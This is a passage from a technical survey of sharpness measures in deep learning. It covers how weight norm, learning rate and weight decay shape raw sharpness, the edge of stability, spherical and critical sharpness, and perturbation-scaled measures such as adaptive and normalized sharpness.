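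The penalty also only loosely approximates Rényi sharpness. It replaces the Hessian's eigenvalues with the squared entries of the gradient and treats all layers together, so its value changes when layers are rescaled separately. The accuracy gains support the training method, but they don't show that Rényi sharpness is a reliable way to compare trained networks.

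## What sharpness shows during training: learning rate and weight norm

The length of scale-invariant weights affects how fast a network learns but not what it predicts, and the training settings largely determine this length. Raw sharpness during training therefore depends strongly on the learning rate and weight decay. This makes it a poor basis for comparing finished networks but a good way to judge whether training is close to becoming unstable.

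### The effective learning rate

Write $\theta = w/\|w\|$ for the direction of a scale-invariant weight vector. The gradient at $w$ is the gradient at $\theta$ divided by $\|w\|$, so dividing a plain gradient step by $\|w_t\|$ gives

$$\frac{w_{t+1}}{\|w_t\|} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{\|w_t\|^2}\,\nabla L(\theta_t).$$

The right side is a gradient step on weights of length one, with learning rate $\eta/\|w_t\|^2$, called the effective learning rate. Doubling the weight norm divides it by four. Van Laarhoven used it to explain why weight decay helps normalized networks even though it can't make their functions simpler. Weight decay shortens the weights, which makes them change direction faster.

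Without weight decay, every step increases the weight norm, so the effective learning rate falls even if $\eta$ is constant. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, tracked the effective learning rate in the first layer of a ResNet-32 trained on CIFAR-100. It fell by a factor of ten over the first 50 epochs without weight decay, but stayed roughly constant with weight decay until the next scheduled cut in $\eta$.

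They then trained a network without weight decay, but after each epoch they rescaled every normalized layer to the norm it had at the same epoch of a run with weight decay. Rescaling does not change the network's current predictions, so it could only affect later training. The rescaling closed almost all of the gap in test accuracy between training with and without weight decay. Adding ordinary weight decay to the unnormalized output layer closed the rest.

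This experiment suggests why weight decay often makes networks both sharper and more accurate. Weight decay shrinks the weight norm, which directly raises the raw sharpness. The smaller norm also raises the effective learning rate, which changes the function the network learns. Since both effects come from the smaller norm, the higher sharpness need not contribute to the higher accuracy.

### How gradient steps and weight decay balance

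Gradient steps lengthen the weights and weight decay shortens them. Let $G$ be the root-mean-square length of the mini-batch gradient at unit-length weights. The gradient is perpendicular to $w$, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared norm after one step is, on average,

$$\|w_{t+1}\|^2 = (1-\eta\lambda)^2\|w_t\|^2 + \frac{\eta^2G^2}{\|w_t\|^2}.$$

The norm stops changing when the two effects cancel. Ignoring the tiny term in $\eta^2\lambda^2$, this happens when $2\eta\lambda\|w\|^2 = \eta^2G^2/\|w\|^2$, which gives

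$$\|w\|^2 = G\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{2\lambda}}, \qquad \frac{\eta}{\|w\|^2} = \frac{\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}}{G}.$$

The squared norm is proportional to $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$ and the effective learning rate to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$. At each step the weights turn by $\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$ radians, the product of the effective rate and the gradient length $G$. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.0005$, this is 0.01 radians, or about 0.6 degrees.

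Van Laarhoven's formulas imply an effective learning rate proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$, not the $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$ listed in his table. He derived $\|w\|\propto(\eta/\lambda)^{1/4}$, and dividing $\eta$ by $\|w\|^2$ gives $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$. His experiments also support this, since the best learning rate for a small batch-normalized network on CIFAR-10 was proportional to $1/\lambda$, which keeps $\eta\lambda$ constant.

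Later papers give the correct dependence. Chiley, Sharapov and colleagues (2019), in *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks*, define the effective rate as the relative change in the weights per step and obtain $\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$. They also criticize van Laarhoven for treating the batch mean and variance as constants. The balance above does not make that assumption.

Suppose two runs reach the same weight direction with the same $\eta$ and $G$, but one uses 100 times as much weight decay. The run with more decay has a squared norm one tenth as large, so its raw sharpness is 10 times as large, although both networks compute the same function.

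Two training runs can even compute the same function at every step and still differ in raw sharpness. This happens, for example, when two runs train a network in which every weight is scale-invariant, using the same batches. The first run uses $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.0005$. The second uses $\eta=1$ and $\lambda=0.00005$, and starts from the same weights multiplied by $\sqrt{10}$. Weight decay shrinks both sets of weights by the same fraction. In the second run each gradient is $\sqrt{10}$ times smaller but the learning rate is ten times larger, so each step is $\sqrt{10}$ times longer. The second network's weights therefore remain exactly $\sqrt{10}$ times as long, and its raw sharpness is always a tenth of the first network's. Training can thus produce equivalent networks with different sharpness, without anyone rescaling a trained network by hand.

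Li, Lyu and Arora (2020), in *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*, call the product $\eta\lambda$ the intrinsic learning rate. They modeled stochastic gradient descent as a continuous random process and found the same balance, with the gradient noise in place of $G$. In their experiments, a batch-normalized network that trained long enough reached an equilibrium in the functions it computed, which depended only on $\eta\lambda$. They conjecture that the number of steps needed to reach this equilibrium is proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda)$.

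The weight norm can also take a long time to settle. According to their equation, if the noise stays constant, the fourth power of the norm approaches its final value with a time constant of $1/(4\eta\lambda)$ steps. This is 5,000 steps for $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.0005$, and 50,000 after a tenfold cut in the learning rate. A network measured soon after such a cut may still have the norm that the earlier, higher rate produced. Van Laarhoven's measured norms likewise resembled the formula's predictions only at settings where training had time to converge.

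### How Adam differs

Adam divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of that entry's typical size. Increasing the weight norm shrinks the gradient, but this division cancels the change, so the step length doesn't depend on the weight norm. A step of the same length still rotates a longer weight vector by a smaller angle, which makes the effective learning rate proportional to $\eta/\|w\|$ instead of $\eta/\|w\|^2$, as it is for SGD.

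Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, worked out the balance for several optimizers, treating each gradient as pure noise. In AdamW, the version of Adam that shrinks the weights directly, each gradient adds about $\eta^2C$ to the squared norm of a vector with $C$ weights. Weight decay removes about $2\eta\lambda\|w\|^2$, so

$$\|w\|^2 \approx \frac{\eta C}{2\lambda}.$$

An older variant adds a squared-norm penalty to the loss. Adam then rescales the penalty's gradient too, so the exponents differ. The last column of the table applies only if the weight direction stays the same.

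| Optimizer | Squared norm proportional to | Angle per step proportional to | Raw sharpness with 100 times more weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent | $(\eta/\lambda)^{1/2}$ | $(\eta\lambda)^{1/2}$ | 10 times larger |
| Adam with a penalty in the loss | $(\eta/\lambda)^{2/3}$ | $(\eta^2\lambda)^{1/3}$ | about 22 times larger |
| AdamW | $\eta/\lambda$ | $(\eta\lambda)^{1/2}$ | 100 times larger |

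Van Laarhoven's row for Adam has the same kind of slip as his row for gradient descent, with $(\eta^2/\lambda)^{1/3}$ where it should have $(\eta^2\lambda)^{1/3}$. His experiments again fit the corrected formula, since the best learning rate was proportional to $1/\sqrt\lambda$, which keeps $\eta^2\lambda$ constant.

Momentum, which carries part of each step over into later ones, also changes the weight norm. Under Kosson and colleagues' formula, adding momentum of 0.9, a common setting, to stochastic gradient descent multiplies the equilibrium squared norm by $\sqrt{10}$. If the weights point in the same direction, this divides raw sharpness by the same factor, about 3.2.

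AdamW should make raw eigenvalue ratios somewhat easier to compare. Under stochastic gradient descent, each layer's norm depends on the size of its own gradients, which can differ between two trained networks. Under AdamW, the equilibrium norm of a scale-invariant group depends only on $\eta$, $\lambda$ and the number of weights in the group. Two networks with the same architecture should therefore have similar relative norms once both reach equilibrium, although unnormalized parameters can still change the eigenvalue ratios.

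### The edge of stability

The learning rate affects raw sharpness more directly under full-batch gradient descent. On a quadratic bowl, the weights diverge if the largest curvature exceeds $2/\eta$. Cohen and colleagues found that while a neural network's raw sharpness was below $2/\eta$, it tended strongly to rise toward that limit, which they call progressive sharpening. Once it crossed the limit, the weights swung back and forth along the direction of largest curvature, and the swings grew until the loss spiked.

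Training did not diverge, however. Raw sharpness stayed at or just above $2/\eta$, and the loss fluctuated from step to step but fell over longer periods. Cohen and colleagues observed this behavior, known as the edge of stability, in fully connected and convolutional networks, with and without batch normalization, and in a transformer.

They also trained a small network at $\eta=2/200$, and its sharpness reached about 200. When they reduced the learning rate to $2/300$ after 6,000 steps, sharpness immediately began to rise again until it reached the new limit of 300.

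The effect is large in standard networks. Cohen and colleagues trained a batch-normalized VGG on CIFAR-10 with an accurate approximation to infinitely small steps, and the network's raw sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. Keeping sharpness below gradient descent's limit throughout would have required a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. Training took 329 steps at a learning rate of 0.16, for which the limit is 12.5.

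At the edge of stability, raw sharpness mostly reflects the learning rate. Networks trained at rates of 0.01 and 0.02 have sharpness near 200 and 100 respectively, whatever functions they have learned. This is how raising the learning rate could lower the sharpness of Kaur and colleagues' large-batch networks without improving their test accuracy.

Sharpness doesn't always stay near $2/\eta$. With cross-entropy loss, it usually drops late in training as the predictions become more confident. Standard momentum of 0.9 raises the limit from $2/\eta$ to $3.8/\eta$. With small batches, sharpness doesn't settle at a value predictable from the training settings, though higher learning rates and smaller batches both tend to lower it.

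### Whether batch normalization smooths the loss

The edge of stability also bears on a dispute about why batch normalization works. Santurkar and colleagues argued in 2018 that it makes the loss smoother along the path of training. Their measure, effective smoothness, is the largest change in the gradient per unit of distance as the weights move against the gradient:

$$\max_{0<\gamma\le\alpha}\ \frac{\|\nabla L(w)-\nabla L(w-\gamma\nabla L(w))\|}{\|\gamma\nabla L(w)\|}.$$

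A smaller value means a smoother loss, despite the name. The number $\alpha$ sets how far to look, and $\alpha=\eta$ covers exactly one training step.

In an appendix experiment, Cohen and colleagues trained two convolutional networks with full-batch gradient descent, one with batch normalization and one without, at the same learning rates. In both networks, raw sharpness and effective smoothness rose to about $2/\eta$ and stayed there. The normalized network still trained faster at every learning rate.

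Cohen and colleagues also reinterpreted the earlier evidence. Santurkar and colleagues had trained a VGG network by stochastic gradient descent at $\eta=0.1$. Its effective smoothness stayed around 20, which is again $2/\eta$, with and without normalization. Normalization made it vary less erratically but did not lower it. In another experiment, on a network without nonlinear functions, normalization greatly lowered the measure, but Santurkar and colleagues had measured it over a distance 30 times as long as a training step. When Cohen and colleagues measured it over only one step, it was $2/\eta$ both with and without normalization.

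This is good evidence against the claim that batch normalization lowers curvature along the path of full-batch training at a given learning rate, but it doesn't show that normalization leaves the loss surface unchanged. The learning rate holds both networks at the same sharpness, so the comparison could hardly have shown a difference. Cohen and colleagues accept that the result at 30 times the step length may explain why normalized networks tolerate higher learning rates. That result is also hard to interpret, because effective smoothness depends on weight norm, just as raw sharpness does.

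### Spherical sharpness

More weight decay shortens the weights, which should raise raw sharpness, but full-batch gradient descent keeps raw sharpness near $2/\eta$. The weights therefore have to move to a direction with lower curvature at unit length. Lyu and colleagues proved that gradient descent does this under certain conditions. They assume that every weight in the network is scale-invariant and define spherical sharpness as

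$$s(w) = \lambda_{\max}\!\left(\nabla^2L\!\left(\frac{w}{\|w\|}\right)\right) = \|w\|^2\,\lambda_{\max}\big(\nabla^2L(w)\big).$$

Multiplying all the weights by a common factor leaves the spherical sharpness $s$ unchanged. When raw sharpness is $2/\eta$, spherical sharpness is $2\|w\|^2/\eta$, or 2 divided by the effective learning rate. Spherical sharpness can therefore fall while raw sharpness stays constant, if the weight norm falls.

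The proof begins near a minimum, where the gradient is small. Weight decay outweighs the gradient steps there, so the weight norm shrinks and the effective learning rate rises until it reaches about $2/s$, the edge of stability.

A simple model shows what happens next. Picture a curved valley whose floor consists of minima. Let $p$ be the position along the floor, $x$ the distance from it, and $s(p)$ the curvature across the valley, so that the loss is $\tfrac12s(p)x^2$. One step with effective rate $2/s$ changes the coordinates as follows:

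$$x \to \left(1-\frac2s\,s\right)x = -x, \qquad p \to p-\frac2s\cdot\frac12\,s'(p)\,x^2 = p-\frac{s'(p)}{s(p)}\,x^2.$$

The weights jump to the opposite wall of the valley and also move a little along the floor, always toward lower curvature. With infinitely small steps, the weights would settle on the floor and stay there, so this movement toward lower curvature depends on steps of finite size.

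Changes in the weight norm limit the jumps. Wide jumps produce large gradients, which increase the norm and lower the effective learning rate, so the jumps shrink. Weight decay then reduces the norm until the jumps grow again. Lyu and colleagues show that, averaged over these cycles, the direction of the weights closely follows a path of decreasing spherical sharpness, with progress per step proportional to $\eta\lambda$.

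The theorem requires full-batch training, a smooth loss, a small $\eta\lambda$, a starting point near a smooth surface of minima, and a unique largest eigenvalue. Lyu and colleagues leave mini-batch training and networks with unnormalized layers to future work.

Their main experiment trained a VGG-11, modified so that every weight was scale-invariant, on CIFAR-10. The network reached 100% training accuracy after about 680 steps. Over roughly the next 47,000 steps, spherical sharpness kept falling and test accuracy rose from 69.1% to 72.0%. Training then became unstable for a time, after which test accuracy reached 84.3%. Without weight decay, accuracy stopped at 66.4%, and without normalization it was 56.8%.

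Only 2.9 of the 15.2 points gained came during the long, steady decline that resembles the behavior in the theorem. The rest came after training became unstable, which the theorem doesn't cover. The run also can't separate the effect of lower spherical sharpness from other effects of continued training with weight decay.

In a matrix-completion experiment, a batch-normalized model that could represent matrices of any rank was trained to recover a 50-by-50 matrix of rank 2 from 800 of its 2,500 entries. From about step 2,000, spherical sharpness dropped steeply, the model moved toward a low-rank solution, and the test loss fell from 1.12 to 0.013. Lyu and colleagues do not explain why lower spherical sharpness favors low rank.

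The explanation is complete for linear regression with batch normalization, where the path of decreasing spherical sharpness ends at the linear model that fits the data with the smallest weights. People traditionally expect weight decay to favor this solution, but here the jumps across the valley produce it.

### Layers with different norms

Spherical sharpness corrects for rescaling all the weights by one common factor, but each normalized layer can be rescaled by its own factor. In the two-layer example, the nonzero eigenvalues are $10/c_1^2$ and $2/c_2^2$, and the squared norm of the whole weight vector is $c_1^2+c_2^2$, so the spherical sharpness is $(c_1^2+c_2^2)$ times the larger eigenvalue.

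| Norms $(c_1,c_2)$ | Raw sharpness | Spherical sharpness | Largest eigenvalue of the block-scaled Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$ | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| $(10,10)$ | 0.1 | 20 | 10 |
| $(1,10)$ | 10 | 1010 | 10 |
| $(\sqrt5,1)$ | 2 | 12 | 10 |

All four networks compute the same function, but their spherical sharpness ranges from 12 to 1010. It changes between $(1,1)$ and $(1,10)$, even though raw sharpness is the same at both.

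The example also shows why a fall in spherical sharpness during training is hard to interpret. Starting near $(1,10)$, gradient descent with weight decay would oscillate in the first layer, where the curvature is largest. The resulting gradients would lengthen the first layer's weights relative to the second's, moving the norms toward the ratio $\sqrt5:1$. Spherical sharpness could fall from 1010 to almost 12 without any change in the function at the minimum. In the VGG-11 run the function did change, since test accuracy rose, but changes in the layers' relative norms could still have caused some of the fall in spherical sharpness. Tracking the block-scaled Hessian would show how much of the fall they caused.

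### Weight norm and loss spikes

Correcting sharpness for weight norm would be a mistake when the question is whether training is stable, because stability depends on that norm. Gradient descent takes its steps in the ordinary weight coordinates, so a step that is safe when the weight norm is large can overshoot badly when it is small.

In *Weight-norm Criticality*, Li and colleagues turn the limit on sharpness into a limit on the norm. For a group of scale-invariant weights $u$, let $\rho=\|u\|^2\lambda_{\max}(H_{uu})$, which does not depend on the length of $u$. The largest curvature in these weights is $\rho/\|u\|^2$, and the whole network is at least that sharp. Keeping it below $2/\eta$ requires

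$$\|u\| \ge \sqrt{\frac{\eta\rho}{2}}.$$

Each layer has its own boundary. In the two-layer example, $\rho$ is 10 for the first layer and 2 for the second, so at $\eta=0.05$ their norms must be at least 0.5 and 0.22. Training can still be unstable when every layer's norm is above its boundary, because unnormalized parameters or interactions between layers can also raise the whole network's sharpness above the limit.

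Combining this boundary with the earlier balance shows when weight decay becomes dangerous. The equilibrium norm lies below the boundary if

$$G < \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{\eta\lambda}{2}}.$$

Strong weight decay and the small gradients of a network that already fits its training data both make this more likely. In 2020, Li and colleagues saw it happen in a network with small gradients. They trained a 32-layer residual network on 1,000 images with full-batch gradient descent and weight decay. The network easily reached 100% training accuracy but could not stay there, and its loss kept jumping back up.

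Crossing the boundary does not always raise the loss, because the gradient may have almost no component in the steepest direction. For their tests, the 2026 authors therefore replaced the largest curvature with the curvature along the layer's gradient $g_u$:

$$\rho_{\text{grad}} = \|u\|^2\,\frac{g_u^\top H_{uu}\,g_u}{\|g_u\|^2}, \qquad \text{spike boundary} = \sqrt{\frac{\eta\rho_{\text{grad}}}{2}}.$$

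In fully connected networks with batch normalization, trained on handwritten digits and on a simple regression task, large spikes in the loss coincided with periods when the first layer's norm stayed below its spike boundary. Other normalized layers behaved similarly. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, some of the four blocks examined crossed their boundaries more readily than others.

If the loss is roughly quadratic, a gradient step raises it exactly when the curvature along the whole gradient exceeds $2/\eta$, so it is not very surprising that a closely related condition coincides with spikes. Li and colleagues also filtered out brief crossings, which often cause no visible spike. Their more useful finding is that the norm and curvature of a single layer can be enough to locate the problem.

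Their other experiments support the idea that weight decay contributes to spikes, without relying on the boundary. On handwritten digits, stronger weight decay caused more pronounced spikes with batch or layer normalization, but not in the same network without normalization. A transformer with 187 million parameters also had more spikes as weight decay rose from 0 to 0.5 and then to 1. Removing weight decay from its feed-forward blocks made spikes rarer and lowered the training loss. The formula for the boundary doesn't apply directly to this model because the model is not exactly scale-invariant and was trained with AdamW.

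### Critical sharpness in large language models

The usual methods for measuring the largest Hessian eigenvalue of a large language model can need hundreds of repeated calculations. Each involves second derivatives, which some of the fast software for training transformers does not support. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) avoid second derivatives by testing directly how large a step the model can take.

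Let $\Delta$ be the direction of the next update, so that the new weights are $w-\eta\Delta$. The critical learning rate $\eta_c$ is the smallest rate at which this step increases the loss, and critical sharpness is $2/\eta_c$. To find $\eta_c$, one doubles or halves a trial rate until there are values on both sides of $\eta_c$, then repeatedly halves the interval between them. This usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss.

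For plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss, critical sharpness is the curvature along the gradient. It is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted by the squared component of the gradient along each eigenvector, so it can't exceed raw sharpness. If the eigenvalues are 20 and 1 and the gradient has equal components along both eigenvectors, critical sharpness is 10.5 and raw sharpness is 20. The two are equal only if the gradient points along the direction of highest curvature.

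In small networks trained with full batches, critical sharpness stayed nearly constant at first and then jumped to $2/\eta$, while raw sharpness rose more gradually. In transformers trained with AdamW, it followed the largest eigenvalue of a Hessian adjusted for Adam's scaling of each weight. The stability limit for that eigenvalue is

$$\left(\frac2\eta-\lambda\right)\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1},$$

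where $\beta_1$ is Adam's momentum setting. At the common value of 0.9, the limit is about $38/\eta$. Critical sharpness fluctuated below this limit while the learning rate was constant and rose when the rate came down.

Kalra and colleagues then measured saved versions of OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. Critical sharpness fell quickly at the start of pre-training on 4 trillion tokens, then rose through the rest of it and through a further stage on 50 billion tokens. This is evidence of progressive sharpening at a realistic scale, but their evidence for the edge of stability comes from smaller models.

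Part of the rise could come from a shrinking weight norm. OLMo-2's learning rate fell for most of this time, and under AdamW the equilibrium squared norm is proportional to $\eta/\lambda$. For exactly scale-invariant weights, a tenfold cut in the learning rate would eventually reduce the norm by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$. Adam's step length does not depend on the norm, so critical sharpness would rise by the same factor, about 3.2, even if the function stayed the same.

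Measurements made at the same weights can be compared without correcting for the weight norm. Starting from a single version of OLMo-2, Kalra and colleagues calculated updates from different mixtures of mathematics and general pre-training text, and measured how large a step they could take along each update before the loss on various tasks increased. The mixture with the largest step that didn't raise the loss on any of the tasks contained about 70% pre-training text. When they trained on the mixtures, the best compromise between gaining mathematical skill and keeping general knowledge was about 60% pre-training text.

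## Measures that scale the perturbation to the weights

A step of fixed length disturbs small weights more than large ones, so sharpness depends on the weight norm. Several measures remove this dependence by scaling the permitted step with the weights. If a normalized filter becomes ten times as long, the permitted step also becomes ten times as long, and the function changes by the same amount as before.

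Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, give a general condition for this to work. Write each permitted perturbation as $T_wz$, where $z$ is any vector of length at most $\rho$ and the matrix $T_w$ depends on the weights. Adaptive sharpness is the largest loss increase that such a perturbation causes:

$$\max_{\|z\|\le\rho} L(w+T_wz)-L(w).$$

Let $A$ be a diagonal matrix of positive factors that rescales the weights without changing the loss, so $L(Aw)=L(w)$ for every $w$. If $T_{Aw}=AT_w$, then

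$$L(Aw+T_{Aw}z) = L\big(A(w+T_wz)\big) = L(w+T_wz).$$

Every $z$ gives the same loss before and after the rescaling, so the maximum is the same too. The argument holds for any radius and also for an average over random $z$.

At a minimum of the loss, adaptive sharpness with a small radius is approximately

$$\frac{\rho^2}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}\big(T_w^\top H\,T_w\big).$$

If $T_w$ multiplies each scale-invariant group by its norm and leaves the other parameters unchanged, the matrix in parentheses is the block-scaled Hessian. Other choices of $T_w$ remove the effect of other symmetries, and different choices can rank the same two networks differently by flatness.

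### One scale per filter or one per weight

Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2019) designed a sharpness measure for batch-normalized networks in *BN-invariant Sharpness Regularizes the Training Model to Better Generalization*. They first show that a fixed radius can fail badly when a layer's weights are small enough for the ball around them to contain the point where they are all zero. At that point the network's output does not depend on its input, so the measured sharpness is at least the loss increase from making a constant prediction.

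Their BN-sharpness looks along a line through the weights. The direction $v$ must have the same length as the weights in every normalized filter, and all the unnormalized parameters together get length one. For a distance $r$ and a power $p$, the measure is

$$\max_v\left(\frac1r\int_{-r}^{r}\left|\frac{L(w+tv)-L(w)}{r}\right|^p dt\right)^{1/p}.$$

At $t=0.1$, every filter has moved by a tenth of its own length along the steepest permitted direction. A filter-normalized plot scales the movement in the same way but uses a random direction. Multiplying a filter by $c$ also multiplies its component of every permitted direction by $c$, so the loss along each line stays the same.

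Near a minimum, BN-sharpness with a small $r$ is proportional to the largest value of $v^\top Hv$. Because every filter moves by the same fraction of its length, the measure adds up curvature across filters. In the two-layer example with block-scaled eigenvalues 10 and 2, the largest value of $v^\top Hv$ is $10 + 2 = 12$, whatever the norms are.

BN-sharpness can still change when the unnormalized parameters are rescaled in ways that cancel out, such as when the last normalization layer's scales and shifts grow and the output weights shrink to compensate. The integral takes little compute because it has only one dimension, but finding the steepest direction takes repeated gradient steps that keep each part of $v$ at its required length. A faster approximation uses the gradient's direction within each group.

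Elementwise adaptive sharpness scales the perturbation to each weight by that weight's absolute value, with $T_w=\operatorname{diag}(|w_1|,|w_2|,\dots)$. Multiplying a weight by a positive factor multiplies its absolute value by the same factor, so the condition holds for every rescaling of individual weights that preserves the loss. This includes rescaling normalized filters and shifting scale between rectifier layers or units.

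Andriushchenko and colleagues checked which symmetries of ResNets and vision transformers elementwise scaling of the perturbation accounts for. In a ResNet, one can multiply a batch normalization layer's scales and shifts by $\alpha$ and divide the next convolution's weights by $\alpha$ without changing the network's function. In a transformer, one can do the same by multiplying the query matrix by $\alpha$ and dividing the key matrix by $\alpha$. With elementwise scaling, neither change affects the measured sharpness. One can also rescale two linear layers in this way when a smooth nonlinear function separates them, but this preserves the network's function only approximately.

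For a small radius at a minimum, Andriushchenko and colleagues derive the limits

$$S_{\max}\approx\frac{\rho^2}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}\big(H\odot|w||w|^\top\big), \qquad S_{\text{avg}}\approx\frac{\rho^2}{2}\sum_i w_i^2H_{ii}.$$

Here $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so the scaled matrix has $|w_i||w_j|H_{ij}$ in row $i$ and column $j$. Away from a minimum, the worst case again depends on the slope and is roughly $\rho\,\||w|\odot\nabla L\|$.

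Kwon and colleagues also define a filterwise version, which scales the weights of each convolutional filter by the filter's length and every other weight by its own absolute value. The two versions are therefore identical in a network without convolutional layers.

They present both versions as corrections for rescaling individual units. But the filterwise version, like filter-normalized plots, fails when only part of a filter is rescaled, for example to compensate for a larger scale and shift in one channel of the previous layer. Elementwise scaling handles this case correctly.

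Finding the worst-case perturbation requires optimization. Andriushchenko and colleagues used Auto-PGD, a gradient-ascent method that adjusts its step size automatically, and found that 20 steps were typically enough. Replacing the loss with its linear approximation gives an estimate of the perturbation in one step, $\delta=\rho\,T_w^2g/\|T_wg\|$, where $g$ is the gradient.

### Where exact invariance fails in practice

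Kwon and colleagues add a small constant $\xi$ to each scale for numerical stability, so weight $i$ gets the scale $|w_i|+\xi$. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) notes that this makes the invariance approximate. With $\xi=0.01$, shrinking a weight from 0.001 to 0.0001 lowers its scale only from 0.011 to 0.0101.

Kwon and colleagues regard the box measure of Keskar and colleagues as a special case of elementwise adaptive sharpness. But that measure lets a weight $w_i$ move by up to $\epsilon(|w_i|+1)$, and the added 1 dominates when the weight is small. A weight of 0.05 can move by $1.05\epsilon$, and a weight of 0.10 by $1.10\epsilon$. The box therefore barely changes when weights of this size double, which supports the view of Andriushchenko and colleagues that the measure reduces the scale problem without solving it.

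Rescaling a layer can rescale its biases, so there is reason to scale the perturbations to them too. However, Kwon and colleagues point out that sharpness in rectifier networks can also depend on shifts of the biases, and that correcting for this requires a constant scale. A scale that depends only on the bias itself can't correct for both rescaling and shifts.

*Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary* (2026) shows that such details can matter. It trained a rectifier network with 64 hidden units to separate concentric circles, then multiplied the first layer's weights and biases by factors from 0.1 to 10 and divided the second layer's weights by the same factors. The function stayed the same, but the measured elementwise adaptive sharpness changed. Exact elementwise scaling of all the parameters would have prevented this, so the cause must lie in the implementation, perhaps in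 an added constant or the treatment of the biases.

### Scales derived from a generalization bound

In *Normalized Flat Minima*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2019) derive the scale of the perturbation from a PAC-Bayes bound. Such a bound applies to a network whose weights are drawn at random from a distribution $Q$, usually the trained weights plus noise. With high probability, the network's expected test error is at most its average training error plus a penalty for the difference between $Q$ and a distribution $P$ chosen before training.

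Suppose $Q$ adds Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to a layer with weight matrix $W$. The noise raises the training loss by about $\tfrac12\sigma^2\operatorname{tr}(H_W)$, where $H_W$ is the layer's block of the Hessian. If $P$ is centered at zero and has the same variance, the penalty is $\|W\|^2/(2k\sigma^2)$, where $k$ is a positive constant from the bound. More noise therefore raises the training loss but lowers the penalty. The best compromise is

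$$\min_{\sigma^2}\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}(H_W)+\frac{\|W\|^2}{2k\sigma^2}\right)=\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\,\|W\|\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(H_W)}.$$

(The original derivation omits the $\tfrac12$ in the first term, which changes only the constant.)

Tsuzuku and colleagues define matrix-normalized sharpness as the sum of $\|W\|\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(H_W)}$ over all layers. Multiplying a layer's weights by $c$ multiplies their norm by $c$ and divides the square root of the trace by $c$, so the product is unchanged. The best noise level $\sigma$ also grows by a factor of $c$, so the size of the perturbation follows from the bound.

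The variance of $P$ seems to depend on the trained weights here, which a PAC-Bayes bound does not allow. Tsuzuku and colleagues avoid the problem by letting $P$ cover every variance that a floating-point number can represent. This adds only a small constant to the penalty for each matrix.

Using one scale per weight matrix does not correct for rescaling individual rectifier units. In an example from Tsuzuku and colleagues, two 2-by-2 matrices have norms of 5.5 and 13.2. Rescaling the two hidden units in opposite directions raises the norms to 50.0 and 78.1 without changing the function.

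Their full measure, normalized sharpness, therefore gives each row and each column of a matrix its own scale. Writing $h_{ij}$ for the second derivative of the loss with respect to $W_{ij}$, and setting the constant for convenience, the contribution of one matrix is

$$\min_{\sigma,\sigma'}\sum_{i,j}\left(h_{ij}(\sigma_i\sigma'_j)^2+\frac{W_{ij}^2}{(\sigma_i\sigma'_j)^2}\right).$$

Multiplying row $i$ of $W$ by $c$ divides each $h_{ij}$ in that row by $c^2$ and multiplies each $W_{ij}^2$ by $c^2$. Replacing $\sigma_i$ by $c\sigma_i$ restores every term, so the minimum stays the same. The same argument applies to columns. The measure is therefore unchanged by the rescaling of normalized filters, layers and single rectifier units.

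Giving every weight its own scale would also make the measure invariant, but each scale adds to the penalty. A 1,000-by-1,000 matrix needs 2,000 scales with one for each row and each column, and a million with one for each weight. Tsuzuku and colleagues argue that the bound with one scale per weight would be no better than one based on the number of parameters.

The minimization is convex in the logarithms of the scales, so gradient descent can solve it. The second derivatives $h_{ij}$ are harder to obtain. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimate them by comparing the gradient at the weights plus random noise with the gradient at the weights minus the same noise, and set negative estimates to zero. In *Minimum sharpness*, Ibayashi, Hamaguchi and Imaizumi (2021) found this estimate slow and numerically unstable.

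Rescaling the weights can change a generalization bound even when the sharpness measure in it stays the same. The bound that Kwon and colleagues prove for adaptive sharpness, for example, also has a term that grows with $\|w\|^2$. *Scale-invariant Bayesian Neural Networks with Connectivity Tangent Kernel* (2022) makes the same criticism of Tsuzuku and colleagues' bound and gives a bound that does not depend on scale. The sharpness term in this new bound uses the eigenvalues of $J\operatorname{diag}(w)^2J^\top$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights. For squared error at a perfect fit, these are the nonzero eigenvalues of the elementwise-scaled Hessian, up to a constant factor.

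### Perturbing the features instead of the weights

Relative flatness uses the curvature of a single layer. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, 2019) starts with $\|W\|^2\lambda_{\max}(H_W)$, the same product as spherical sharpness but for one layer. Rescaling the whole layer doesn't change this product, because the squared norm and the curvature change by inverse factors, but rescaling individual units can change it.

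They also proposed $w^\top H_ww$ for the incoming weights $w$ of a single unit, which is invariant under every rescaling of individual weights that preserves the function. This version is useless for normalized units, however. The curvature along a scale-invariant weight vector is always zero, so the measure is zero for every such unit, whatever function the network computes. (With stored batch statistics it can be nonzero.)

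Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, derived a better measure by asking how the loss responds to small changes in a layer's inputs, or features. Let $\phi$ be the vector of $m$ features that enter the layer. Changing the features by $A\phi$, for a small matrix $A$, has the same effect as changing the weights by $WA$:

$$W(\phi+A\phi)=(W+WA)\phi.$$

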